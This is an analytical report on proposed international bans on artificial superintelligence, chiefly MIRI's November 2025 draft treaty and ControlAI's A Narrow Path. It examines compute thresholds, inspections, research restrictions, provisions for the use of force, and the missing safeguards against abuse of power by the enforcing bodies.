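# Safeguards against abuse of power in proposed international bans on superintelligence

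## The powers a superintelligence ban would create and how they could be abused

Superintelligence, or ASI for "artificial superintelligence", is AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies are openly trying to build it. Several research and campaign groups want governments to ban it worldwide, and have published plans for an international agreement and an enforcing body (a council, agency or group of states with the power to apply the ban). The two most detailed plans are a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research nonprofit, and *A Narrow Path*, released in October 2024 by ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit.

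Enforcing a worldwide ban on superintelligence would take strong powers, and whoever holds them could use them for other purposes. The proposed bans therefore place limits on the enforcing body, but how far those limits would restrain it is an open question.

### The case for a ban

The case for a ban starts from how engineers make AI. They train a modern system on huge amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and even they understand little of how the result works. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand maybe three percent of what happens inside such a model. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues that nobody has a method for controlling such a system once it is much smarter than its makers and acts on its own. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft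 concludes that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

A ban in one country would not remove that danger, because its rivals could keep developing AI. MIRI treats the race as a coordination problem. Each state benefits from better AI as long as it stays under control, and fears falling behind, though none benefits from AI that escapes control. A country that stops alone gives up those benefits and is still exposed to whatever the others build.

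The British government and the Trump administration both oppose measures of this kind, and the debate over how dangerous superintelligence would be is far from settled. Whichever side is right, an agency with the power to stop superintelligence could abuse that power to stop many other activities.

A ban also needs to define superintelligence, and current definitions differ a lot. MIRI's draft defines it by the ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. A US bill unveiled in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar has a wider definition, covering any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" as well as any system able to destroy or disempower humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's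 AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The White House uses the word even more broadly. At a summit that same month, the United States and China agreed to refer to AI in general as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Under that usage, a mandate over superintelligence would cover all AI, including simple systems such as spam filters.

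### What a ban has to control

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, a computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output misses the target, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this a vast number of times. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic, which engineers measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One addition or multiplication counts as one FLOP. AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations at once.

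Nvidia's H100, the chip that MIRI uses as its unit of computing power, performs roughly 10¹⁵ (a one followed by 15 zeros) operations a second at its peak. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, by MIRI's estimate, and make up a cluster the size of one at a well-funded university lab. At peak speed, they would take about a week to complete 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft starts to require monitoring, and about two years to complete 10²⁴, above which it bans training altogether. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their peak. Companies with far larger clusters passed both thresholds long ago. By a 2025 estimate that MIRI cites, about 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

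*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives two reasons for counting FLOP, even though the worry is about what a model can do. The first is that models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, so the count works as a first filter for dangerous ones. The second is that computing power depends on physical equipment, which can be tracked. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs for the most advanced ones. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a small city, and Miotti points out that the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite pictures. The filter is rough, however, because the link between computing power and capability is an observed pattern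 rather than a law of nature. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the computing that happens after the main training run, including inference.

A limit on training does little unless someone checks compliance, and checking requires several powers. The enforcing body has to know where the chips are, so it needs sales records and some control over where owners keep large clusters. Because records can be false, it also needs the power to inspect sites and compare what it finds with what owners declared. Routine inspections follow a schedule, while challenge inspections happen at short notice after one state raises a suspicion about another. MIRI borrowed the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

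Chip controls and inspections are not enough to enforce a ban, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Miotti expects that within a few years the necessary resources could shrink until monitoring becomes impossible. MIRI therefore proposes restricting some research as well, which would limit what people may study and publish.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and most treaties let members leave (with 12 months' notice, under MIRI's draft). No world police force can compel the rest. But a superintelligence in a country that never signed would threaten members as much as one at home. Miotti would have members respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. MIRI's draft goes further and allows narrow cyber and military attacks as a last resort.

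### Four abuses

The agency could expand its own remit. Some expansion is unavoidable, because algorithms improve and a fixed FLOP limit would eventually permit the systems it was meant to prevent, so somebody must be able to lower it. Scholefield and colleagues describe one plan in which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two specialists in computing thresholds, think it may need revising every couple of months. But the same power would let the agency extend its controls from giant data centres to university labs. Once used to inspecting labs, it might then turn to disinformation or copyright, which have nothing to do with human extinction.

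The strongest states could use the ban against weaker ones. They might excuse a training run at home and punish a similar one abroad, or delay chip shipments to a country over a trade dispute. The governing council in MIRI's draft begins with two members, the United States and China. Strong states can already do some of this without a treaty. In 2026, as Miotti recounts, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both.

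Governments could also use treaty duties as a pretext against their own citizens. A ban obliges each member to police its own territory, and governments can easily use police powers for other purposes. A ministry that wants to see a newspaper's files could announce that the paper's servers might conceal unregistered chips, search them, and say the treaty required it. Limits on research make this easier, since an official can then treat a conversation or a draft article as evidence. The penalties may be heavy, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, a purely national measure that allows up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

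Finally, the ban could outlast the reason for it. MIRI presents its agreement as a way to gain time for research into safe design, which implies that the ban might one day be unnecessary. Someone might find a reliable way to control superintelligence, or the fear of it might turn out to be mistaken. By then the agency would have staff, a budget and political allies, and the states that were ahead when the ban began would have a lead to protect, so both might resist ending it. The bill from Sanders and Casar makes the prohibition permanent.

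### Four safeguards

A safeguard is a provision that aims to stop the enforcing body, or states acting through it, from abusing its powers. (Nuclear lawyers use the word for inspections of reactors and fuel, which is almost the reverse: there the safeguard watches the states, and here it restrains the watchers.)

A narrow mandate limits what the enforcing body may act on, for example to AI training runs above a certain size. It is meant to keep the body from expanding its own authority. Whether it works depends largely on who can change the definitions in the mandate.

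Compute-only verification checks compliance by monitoring AI chips and how much computation they do, without monitoring people, ideas or data. This guards against use of the treaty as a pretext against citizens, because inspectors who only count chips and measure their workload have no excuse to read anyone's correspondence. Its weakness is that better algorithms can produce more capable AI with the same amount of computation, which chip monitoring would not detect. Policing research to close that gap would go beyond compute-only verification.

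Distributed enforcement splits detection, decision and punishment among several states or bodies. It is meant to keep the strongest states from using the ban against weaker ones. A state that wanted to punish a rival would need others to confirm the facts and approve the penalty.

Drafters can use sunset clauses and review clauses to guard against a ban that outlasts its reason. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless states renew it, while a review clause requires periodic examination of the power but does not end it. If states cannot agree, the ban lapses under a sunset clause but stays in force under a review clause until its opponents win the votes to end it. A sunset clause is therefore the stronger check on the enforcing body, but it is also riskier if the danger remains when the clause takes effect. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years.

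### When a safeguard constrains

All four of these are written provisions, which an agency or a government can ignore. A safeguard works only if someone other than the restrained party can see the breach, has standing to object, can impose a penalty, and has a motive to do so. Standing means a recognised right to complain to someone who must deal with the complaint. The penalty might be a lost budget, a blocked decision, a dismissal or embarrassment, as long as the offender minds it. Different people can meet these conditions between them if they are in touch, as when an employee spots a breach and tells a government that has standing.

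Suppose a treaty allows its agency to inspect only data centres with more than 16 AI chips. The agency's inspectors visit a university in a small member state and copy the email of a professor who has criticised the agency. The university objects to the breach, but only governments may file complaints. The professor's government doesn't file one because it is waiting for the agency to approve a shipment of chips. A larger member state could also file a complaint, and it could hold up the agency's budget and would welcome a reason to do so. But it never learns of the visit because inspection reports are secret.

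The inspectors can therefore take the email even under a very narrow mandate. If every report had to go to every member within a week, the larger member would find out and the inspectors would have something to lose, even with the mandate worded the same way.

### The plans and where they stand

Proposals for international limits on AI training started to become more common in 2023. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the early ones and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Several of these plans regulate large training runs without banning superintelligence outright.

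| Date | Authors | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Robert Trager and others | International certification of countries' AI rules, with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2023 | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | A treaty to cap training compute worldwide, with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP |
| 2024 | Duncan Cass-Beggs and others | A framework convention that forbids AI of "unacceptable risk" until adequate controls exist |
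| 2024 | PauseAI, a campaign group | A pause that covers models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| October 2024 | Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport | *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan to prevent superintelligence |
| March 2025 | Scholefield and colleagues | A treaty under which AI safety institutes could pause risky development above a compute threshold |
| November 2025 | MIRI | A full draft treaty banning superintelligence, with the United States and China as its first members |

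No government has adopted any of the proposed bans. The closest steps are two national bills, both unlikely to pass. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one on 8 September 2026, and more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister to back it and to seek a global treaty. The government replied that it does not support the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. ControlAI wrote the text, and bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would establish "monitoring and control powers" within the United Kingdom along with the prohibition. The other bill, Sanders–Casar, must pass a US Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

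Diplomacy has moved quickly since September 2026, mostly towards common standards. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), twenty-two leaders and ministers asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The call does not propose a ban, and neither the United States nor China signed it. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, as Aguirre (2026) recorded in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed in November, and its first commitment is a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks.

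At their September summit, the United States and China agreed on a plan for a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, although Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would count. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said the dialogue is under way. In MIRI's sketch of how states might reach its treaty, such communication channels come at the second stage, well before any binding limit on training.

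## What MIRI's draft agreement says about its own enforcers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft agreement. Each of its fifteen articles is followed by notes on the reasons for it and the older treaties it borrows from. The draft leaves many technical details to annexes that nobody has written yet. In MIRI's sketch, states would bring the full agreement into force only at the fourth of six stages.

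Two bodies would run the ban. The Executive Council sets policy and the budget, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB), led by a Director-General, tracks chips, coordinates inspections and updates the technical rules. Other countries that join have no assembly in which to vote.

An earlier version of the agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same limits on AI training as the November version but would have spread power over many more states.

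### The mandate

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. It must also forbid activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows at what point progress becomes irreversible. Parties must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in countries that never joined. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges nuclear powers not to help other states get the bomb, but Scher and colleagues consider this too weak a model for a technology where one breakout would be enough. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so countries outside the agreement also lose access to that hardware.

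On its own, the draft's definition of superintelligence would give the enforcers little to act on, because nobody has built an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for one. Under Article II, the parties therefore presume that any AI development that breaks the training limits without the CTB's authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. This rule would cover a hospital group that trained an oversized model to read X-rays, unless it had obtained an exemption first. The article contains no procedure for proving an innocent aim.

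The definition of AI is also broad, covering any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues adapted it from a US whistleblower bill and admit that it may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker. They kept it broad because banning only machine learning might encourage developers to race towards superintelligence by another method.

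Article VIII extends the mandate to cover research, a step the authors call "normally a bad idea". They include it because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone may train at that level without telling the CTB. A single discovery can lower the requirement even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

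The article therefore restricts work on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on spreading training over scattered machines, evading the limits, and developing better AI chips or better ways of making them. The CTB's Research Controls division classifies this work as either Controlled or Banned research. The parties must monitor Controlled research and open it to the division's review, and they must prevent Banned research. Nobody may fund, host, teach or publish Banned research.

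The draft agreement explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. The strength of this permission depends on who decides which research qualifies. The same division may both interpret the categories and change them, either because conditions have changed or because a researcher, an organisation or a party asks. Every party sends a representative to the division, the only organ in the agreement where small states have a seat. The article sets no voting rule for these representatives.

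The procedure for changing the research categories also has a gap. Article VIII refers such changes to "the process described in Article III", but Article III omits Article VIII from its list of articles under which the CTB may propose ordinary changes, and mentions it only in the clause on emergency changes. The September list included Article VIII, so the omission is probably a mistake, but it leaves the normal route for widening the research ban unclear. Article XIV limits what the CTB can change, since fundamentally revising an article's purpose requires an amendment, which the CTB cannot make.

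### The numbers

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They set the ban slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models below that threshold to be harmless with the algorithms of the time, and wanted a buffer in case algorithms improved.

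A separate ban covers post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training of a model after its main run, and the draft also counts any new training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so the parties could no longer stop people from using them, but could still stop large modifications.

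A set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents counts as a covered cluster if the chips sit in one place, are connected by a network faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on tasks together. This includes every supercomputer. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party must find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities, and send the CTB a register of them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval.

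Owners keep their property. A large data centre can stay where it is, under monitoring, but the owner of a small cluster may have to ship the chips to a bigger site and use them over the internet. The draft sets the limit at 16 because very few individuals own that many H100s and because smaller clusters are hard to find. MIRI thinks finding them gets quite difficult below about 100 chips, but still expects that the CTB might have to lower the limit to eight.

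Article VI, on chip production, contains some of the draft's widest economic powers. The Council may cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the agreement. In setting the cap, it is to allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". Sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking machines need the consent of the whole Council, even between parties. MIRI's reason for the difference is that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory could supply a country for many years after that country had quit the agreement.

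Under Article IV, the CTB can also grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that the Director-General deems safe. An exempted project may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under CTB oversight. Either Council member can veto an exemption.

### Two governments and a Director-General

The Council makes all positive decisions by consensus, so both of its two members must agree. Either member can also veto any CTB decision on its own. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the holder at any time, presumably also by consensus. Council members fund the regular budget and decide how much each contributes. They may invite selected parties to join a debate and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

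Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement on the grounds that the two countries lead in AI, no agreement would work without them, and a small council can change the rules quickly. They take no firm position on who else should join, but expect that states with significant power or leverage over AI may negotiate their way in. The articles contain no procedure for admitting them. MIRI's later summary goes further and describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

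The Director-General has one power to act without asking either government. When delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each member again has a veto.

If a team published a training method ten times as efficient as the old one, the Director-General could lower the monitoring threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP the same day. Laboratories worldwide would then need permission for training runs that had not required it before. The old threshold would return on the thirty-first day unless the United States and China had both agreed to the new one. An emergency change therefore lapses if the Council does nothing, whereas an ordinary CTB decision stands unless a member vetoes it. No clause forbids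 the Director-General from issuing the same emergency change again.

This power was already in the September draft, whose notes explain why. Politicians may hesitate to give technical experts so much authority, and the experts may doubt that politicians can settle hard technical questions in time. The compromise lets the expert act first and the politicians decide within a month, though *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that "many other arrangements could also work".

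### What inspectors may see

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP get the closest scrutiny. Before starting one, the party must report it to the CTB and submit all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the computing needed. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then each approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods from a whitelist kept by the CTB, because a new method would suggest that somebody had been doing restricted research.

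The rule applies in every member country, so a university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would have to wait for both signatures. Either inspector may refuse or demand changes, and Article IV doesn't list permitted grounds or set a deadline. During the run, the CTB may ask for saved copies of the model and can order a pause until it considers the work safe.

The draft agreement pairs this access with rules on handling the data. CTB staff may see the data only under supervision, with a log of who viewed what and protections against copying. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. Scher and colleagues were concerned about health records, trade secrets, banking data and classified files, any of which may appear in training data.

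Article X weakens that protection. It requires the CTB to guard commercial and state secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. No other party has this right. Confidentiality therefore protects a Brazilian laboratory from its competitors and most governments, but not from the two governments on the Council. MIRI thinks neither power would trust a verdict it had not reached through its own analysis, so the agreement has each run a separate verification effort built on its intelligence services.

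Declared data centres must accept permanent monitoring of how their chips are used. Article VII lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and re-running declared work to check that the results match. Under the article, devices on the chips could also let the Council switch them off remotely if it cannot verify compliance. If the CTB judges that no method gives enough assurance, the owner must power down the chips. For facilities that matter to national security, the CTB may rely more on automated checks and let fewer foreigners in. Scher and colleagues included this provision to make the agreement acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, but they warn that other members may think it unfair.

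Checking the research ban means watching people. Article IX suggests several methods without making any of them compulsory:

- American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on something close to them. The researcher's home state may sit in "to ensure no misconduct".
- The CTB could keep track of where such people are employed.
- The two powers could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

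Reports on this work go to the Council and should leave out as much sensitive information as possible. MIRI's authors think the task is manageable because the group is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced models. A broader group would be much larger, since about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and the relevant hardware companies employ around a million. The article has no clause on whether a researcher may decline an interview or bring a lawyer.

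The draft agreement leaves punishment to each state, which must set up or empower an agency to impose penalties "proportionate to the severity of the violation". In a footnote, Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Whistleblowers get the most detailed protection of any individuals in the draft. The parties must protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, along with their family and close associates, from dismissal, threats, prosecution and other retaliation. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts do not count against such a report. Parties also offer asylum and safe passage. MIRI wrote these rules because the NPT has nothing like them, so an informant who tells nuclear inspectors about a secret site has only the protection that domestic law gives. MIRI also considered paying informants, but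 thought that states might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

Article X gives examples of what a whistleblower might report, including concealed chips, secret data centres and false declarations, all of which are ways of hiding AI work from the enforcers. A report that an inspector misused confidential files might also be protected, since the article covers reports of any violation of the agreement. But the complaint would go to the CTB or a government, and the Council would decide on it.

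Challenge inspections have the firmest limits. Any party may request one based on credible information about dangerous AI activities, but the Council must approve it by consensus, so either power can block an inspection of its own sites. After approval, the state concerned has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected and requesting parties must both accept the team's members, and the team gives the Council only information relevant to the agreement. No party has to undergo more than 20 challenge inspections a year, though the Council can change this limit by consensus.

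### The use of force

If inspections or intelligence reveal a project to build superintelligence, Article XII of the draft authorises "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. The target may be a party to the agreement or a country that never signed. The article bases this authority on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to strike first.

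Any party may act without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence that somebody is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement. A state that detects an unauthorised run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to show what the developer intended, because Article II presumes that such a run is aimed at superintelligence.

The action must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Outside emergencies, the state first tries measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, regime change or pursuing wider military goals. The article also prohibits annexation and permanent occupation.

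At the start of an action, or as soon as security permits, the acting state publishes a statement in which it names the activities and assets under attack, explains the protective purpose, and commits to stop once specified conditions are met. The action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed.

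Other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate. The Council reviews every case afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use the remedies in Article XI, which range from extra monitoring and the surrender of AI hardware to calling for sanctions or recommending Protective Actions against the offender.

Arms-control treaties usually don't spell out when states may use force to enforce them. Scher and colleagues do so because they regard the threat of force as central to the agreement, and a state that knows exactly what would provoke an attack is more likely to avoid provoking one. Writing the rules down also let them include limits on misuse. As a legal precedent they cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council take military or other measures to keep the peace. They also point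 to UN sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme and to several attacks on weapons programmes: the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

Article XI sets out a slower procedure. A party that suspects another of breaking the rules, or of misusing Protective Actions, notifies that party, the Director-General and the Council. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Council can take up the dispute. MIRI chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before attacking, though it concedes that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

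### Review, amendment and withdrawal

Article XV makes the agreement's duration unlimited, as is common in treaties of this kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same wording. In the paper that accompanies the articles, Scher and colleagues describe conditions under which the restrictions might be lifted, but leave the details open. Researchers would need a record, over years, of solving problems in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. There would also have to be strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles.

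The Council must invite all parties to the review conference held every three years. The conference assesses whether the agreement is serving its purposes, but Article XIV gives it no power to change anything. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention hold similar conferences every five years. MIRI chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and thinks it might have to be shorter still.

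Only the Council can amend the agreement. It sends a proposal to all parties with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once the Council's own members agree. A party can recommend a change, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. The notes call this a high bar and state that revisions "require substantial support from the parties". That is hard to reconcile with the article, which lets the two governments on the Council amend the agreement for everyone.

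Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule mainly because it stops either government from giving in to short-term pressure and relaxing the limits by itself. They also warn that overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions that burden the public for almost no benefit, and they give this as a reason for careful review. But the consensus rule lets any one council member keep an existing restriction in place for as long as it wishes.

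A party that objects can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording taken from older arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either move all its covered chip clusters and chip-making machines abroad to recipients the Council approves or make them permanently unusable. It can still be a target of Protective Actions afterwards.

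MIRI found nothing this strict in earlier withdrawal clauses. It had in mind North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It also wanted to spare a departing state from attack by making sure that the state had nothing left worth attacking. MIRI mentions harsher options that it did not adopt, such as switches in US and Chinese data centres that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

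### How the drafts differ

The September text would have created an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on existing bodies for chemical and nuclear weapons. The November text keeps its FLOP thresholds, cluster limit, emergency power for the Director-General, unlimited duration and exit terms. Most of the differences concern who makes decisions and who is informed.

| Subject | September 2025 | November 2025 |
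|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected for two years | At first, only the United States and China |
| Assembly of all parties | Meets at least once a year, with one vote each; sets policy, oversees the budget and elects council members | None |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
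| Emergency change after 30 days | Lapses unless a council majority approves it | Lapses unless every council member accepts it |
| Mid-sized training runs | The agency reviews them; no reply within 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | A US and a Chinese inspector must each approve in writing |
| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation, and then informs all parties | The CTB shares it with the United States and China |
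| Amendments | All parties must accept, or none may object within 90 days to a change that the council recommends | The council decides |
| Review of Protective Actions | The council, which reports to the assembly | The council |

Small states lost the most in the revision. Under the September draft, they could elect council members, vote on the budget, block an amendment and learn about violations. They could also complain to the council if the agency took too long to deal with a training run, a right the revision removed along with the 30-day limit.

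The November version is somewhat less strict on researchers than the September version, which had a broader research ban and would have let the agency monitor their whereabouts as well as their jobs. The November version adds a ban on carrying data out of a training facility.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the larger body to show what could work if many governments recognised the danger. Its notes acknowledge that some governments might not trust an agency to stay independent of its most powerful members, and they also consider an agreement between the two leading powers. This would require each power to give up less autonomy, and other states could join later. Scher and colleagues took up this alternative two months after the book. Their draft removes the worry that powerful members will improperly influence a neutral agency, because those members openly run it.

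The later publications did not change the rules. In 2026 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented the paper under the same title at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. That version contains only the main argument, with minor wording changes, and refers readers to the online appendix for the articles.

MIRI's summary is less precise than the treaty text in a few places. It lists sanctions and visa bans among the actions that Article XII authorises, but the article treats them as steps to try before a Protective Action. It calls the Council a possible "neutral arbitrator" of disputes, although both Council members are parties to the agreement and could be on one side of a dispute. It also says that the enforcers "may take steps" to keep a departing state from pursuing superintelligence, but omits that the state must give up its chips.

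### Missing safeguards

Under the draft, the Council decides whether a party has broken the rules, what the consequences should be, and whether an attack was justified. There is no court or higher body to hear an appeal. Scher and colleagues modelled their dispute article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages states to refer cases to the International Court of Justice where appropriate. They mention that provision in their notes but leave it out of their own article.

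Individuals and companies have no right of appeal. If an inspector refuses a training run or the CTB bans a line of research, the laboratory can only ask its government to take up the matter. Article VIII comes closest to giving them a personal right. It allows researchers and organisations to ask the Research Controls division where a boundary lies or to request that it move one, but the division does not have to give reasons or answer by a certain date. Governments can use the dispute procedure to raise any concern about how the agreement works, but its steps and penalties deal only with other parties, not with the CTB.

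MIRI's draft agreement has no sunset clause for itself or for any standing power. Its thirty-day limit on emergency changes works like one, but it covers only changes the Director-General makes alone.

The articles also don't provide for an inspector or auditor of the CTB itself, or set penalties for staff who leak or misuse what they learn. The notes do mention that staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, face criminal punishment for leaks. The CTB does not have to publish its inspection reports or send them to all members. The statement that accompanies a Protective Action appears to be the only document the agreement requires anyone to make public.

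Annexes or national laws could fill some of these gaps. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control as domestic remedies. Under the draft, each state decides whether to adopt them.

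## A Narrow Path and the other plans compared

MIRI's draft leaves enforcement inside each country largely to that country's government. *A Narrow Path* proposes that governments set up national regulators first and build international institutions on top of them later, so most of the plan's early powers would be over domestic companies and researchers. For some time, a national regulator would face only the restraints of its own country.

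### Three phases

In A Narrow Path, Phase 0 (Safety) consists of laws and institutions that countries could adopt immediately, along with a treaty on common prohibitions. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1 (Stability) adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, from causing the controls to collapse. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), researchers would learn how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually build very powerful AI and stay in control of it.

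*A Narrow Path* presents its plan as an answer to the question of what would solve the problem if AI does threaten human extinction. It calls for states to coordinate their response and mentions the dangers of a response imposed unilaterally. So it was written with at least one of the four abuses in mind, the domination of weak states by strong ones, although Phase 0 does more to restrain AI companies than to restrain governments.

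*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes the plan as "defense in depth", a term from military and nuclear engineering for using several barriers, each of which should hold if another fails. Here the barriers to developing superintelligence would be licences, outright prohibitions and compulsory safety arguments. The same arrangement would also give officials several separate grounds on which they could stop a company's harmless project.

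### Prohibitions and licences

Phase 0 prohibits AI systems that improve other AI systems, since a chain of such improvements could quickly escape human control. It also prohibits systems that can break out of the computing environment their operators put them in. Developers must show that a system's behaviour is bounded and predictable by making a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system won't do the dangerous things it might be capable of. Models above a certain size also need a licence.

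A Narrow Path applies its rule on self-improvement only to "found systems", meaning programs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. ChatGPT and practically every other leading model are found systems, because training is a form of optimisation. MIRI's definition of AI could cover any spellchecker, but the definition of found systems would exclude one that a programmer built from a word list. A spellchecker that runs on a small neural network would count as a found system, but it would break the rule only if somebody used it to improve another AI system.

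The safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator can refuse an application if it finds the argument for the system's safety unconvincing, without having to prove that the system is dangerous. That makes sense if a single mistake could be fatal. It also gives officials a great deal of discretion. Nobody yet knows how to write a fully convincing safety case for a large AI model, so a regulator could find fault with almost any application it disliked.

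National regulators would apply these rules with considerable independence from politicians. They could shut down a training run or a whole project, withdraw a licence for good, have a team fired and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve the company and auction its assets. MIRI's draft, by comparison, requires only that states' penalties be proportionate.

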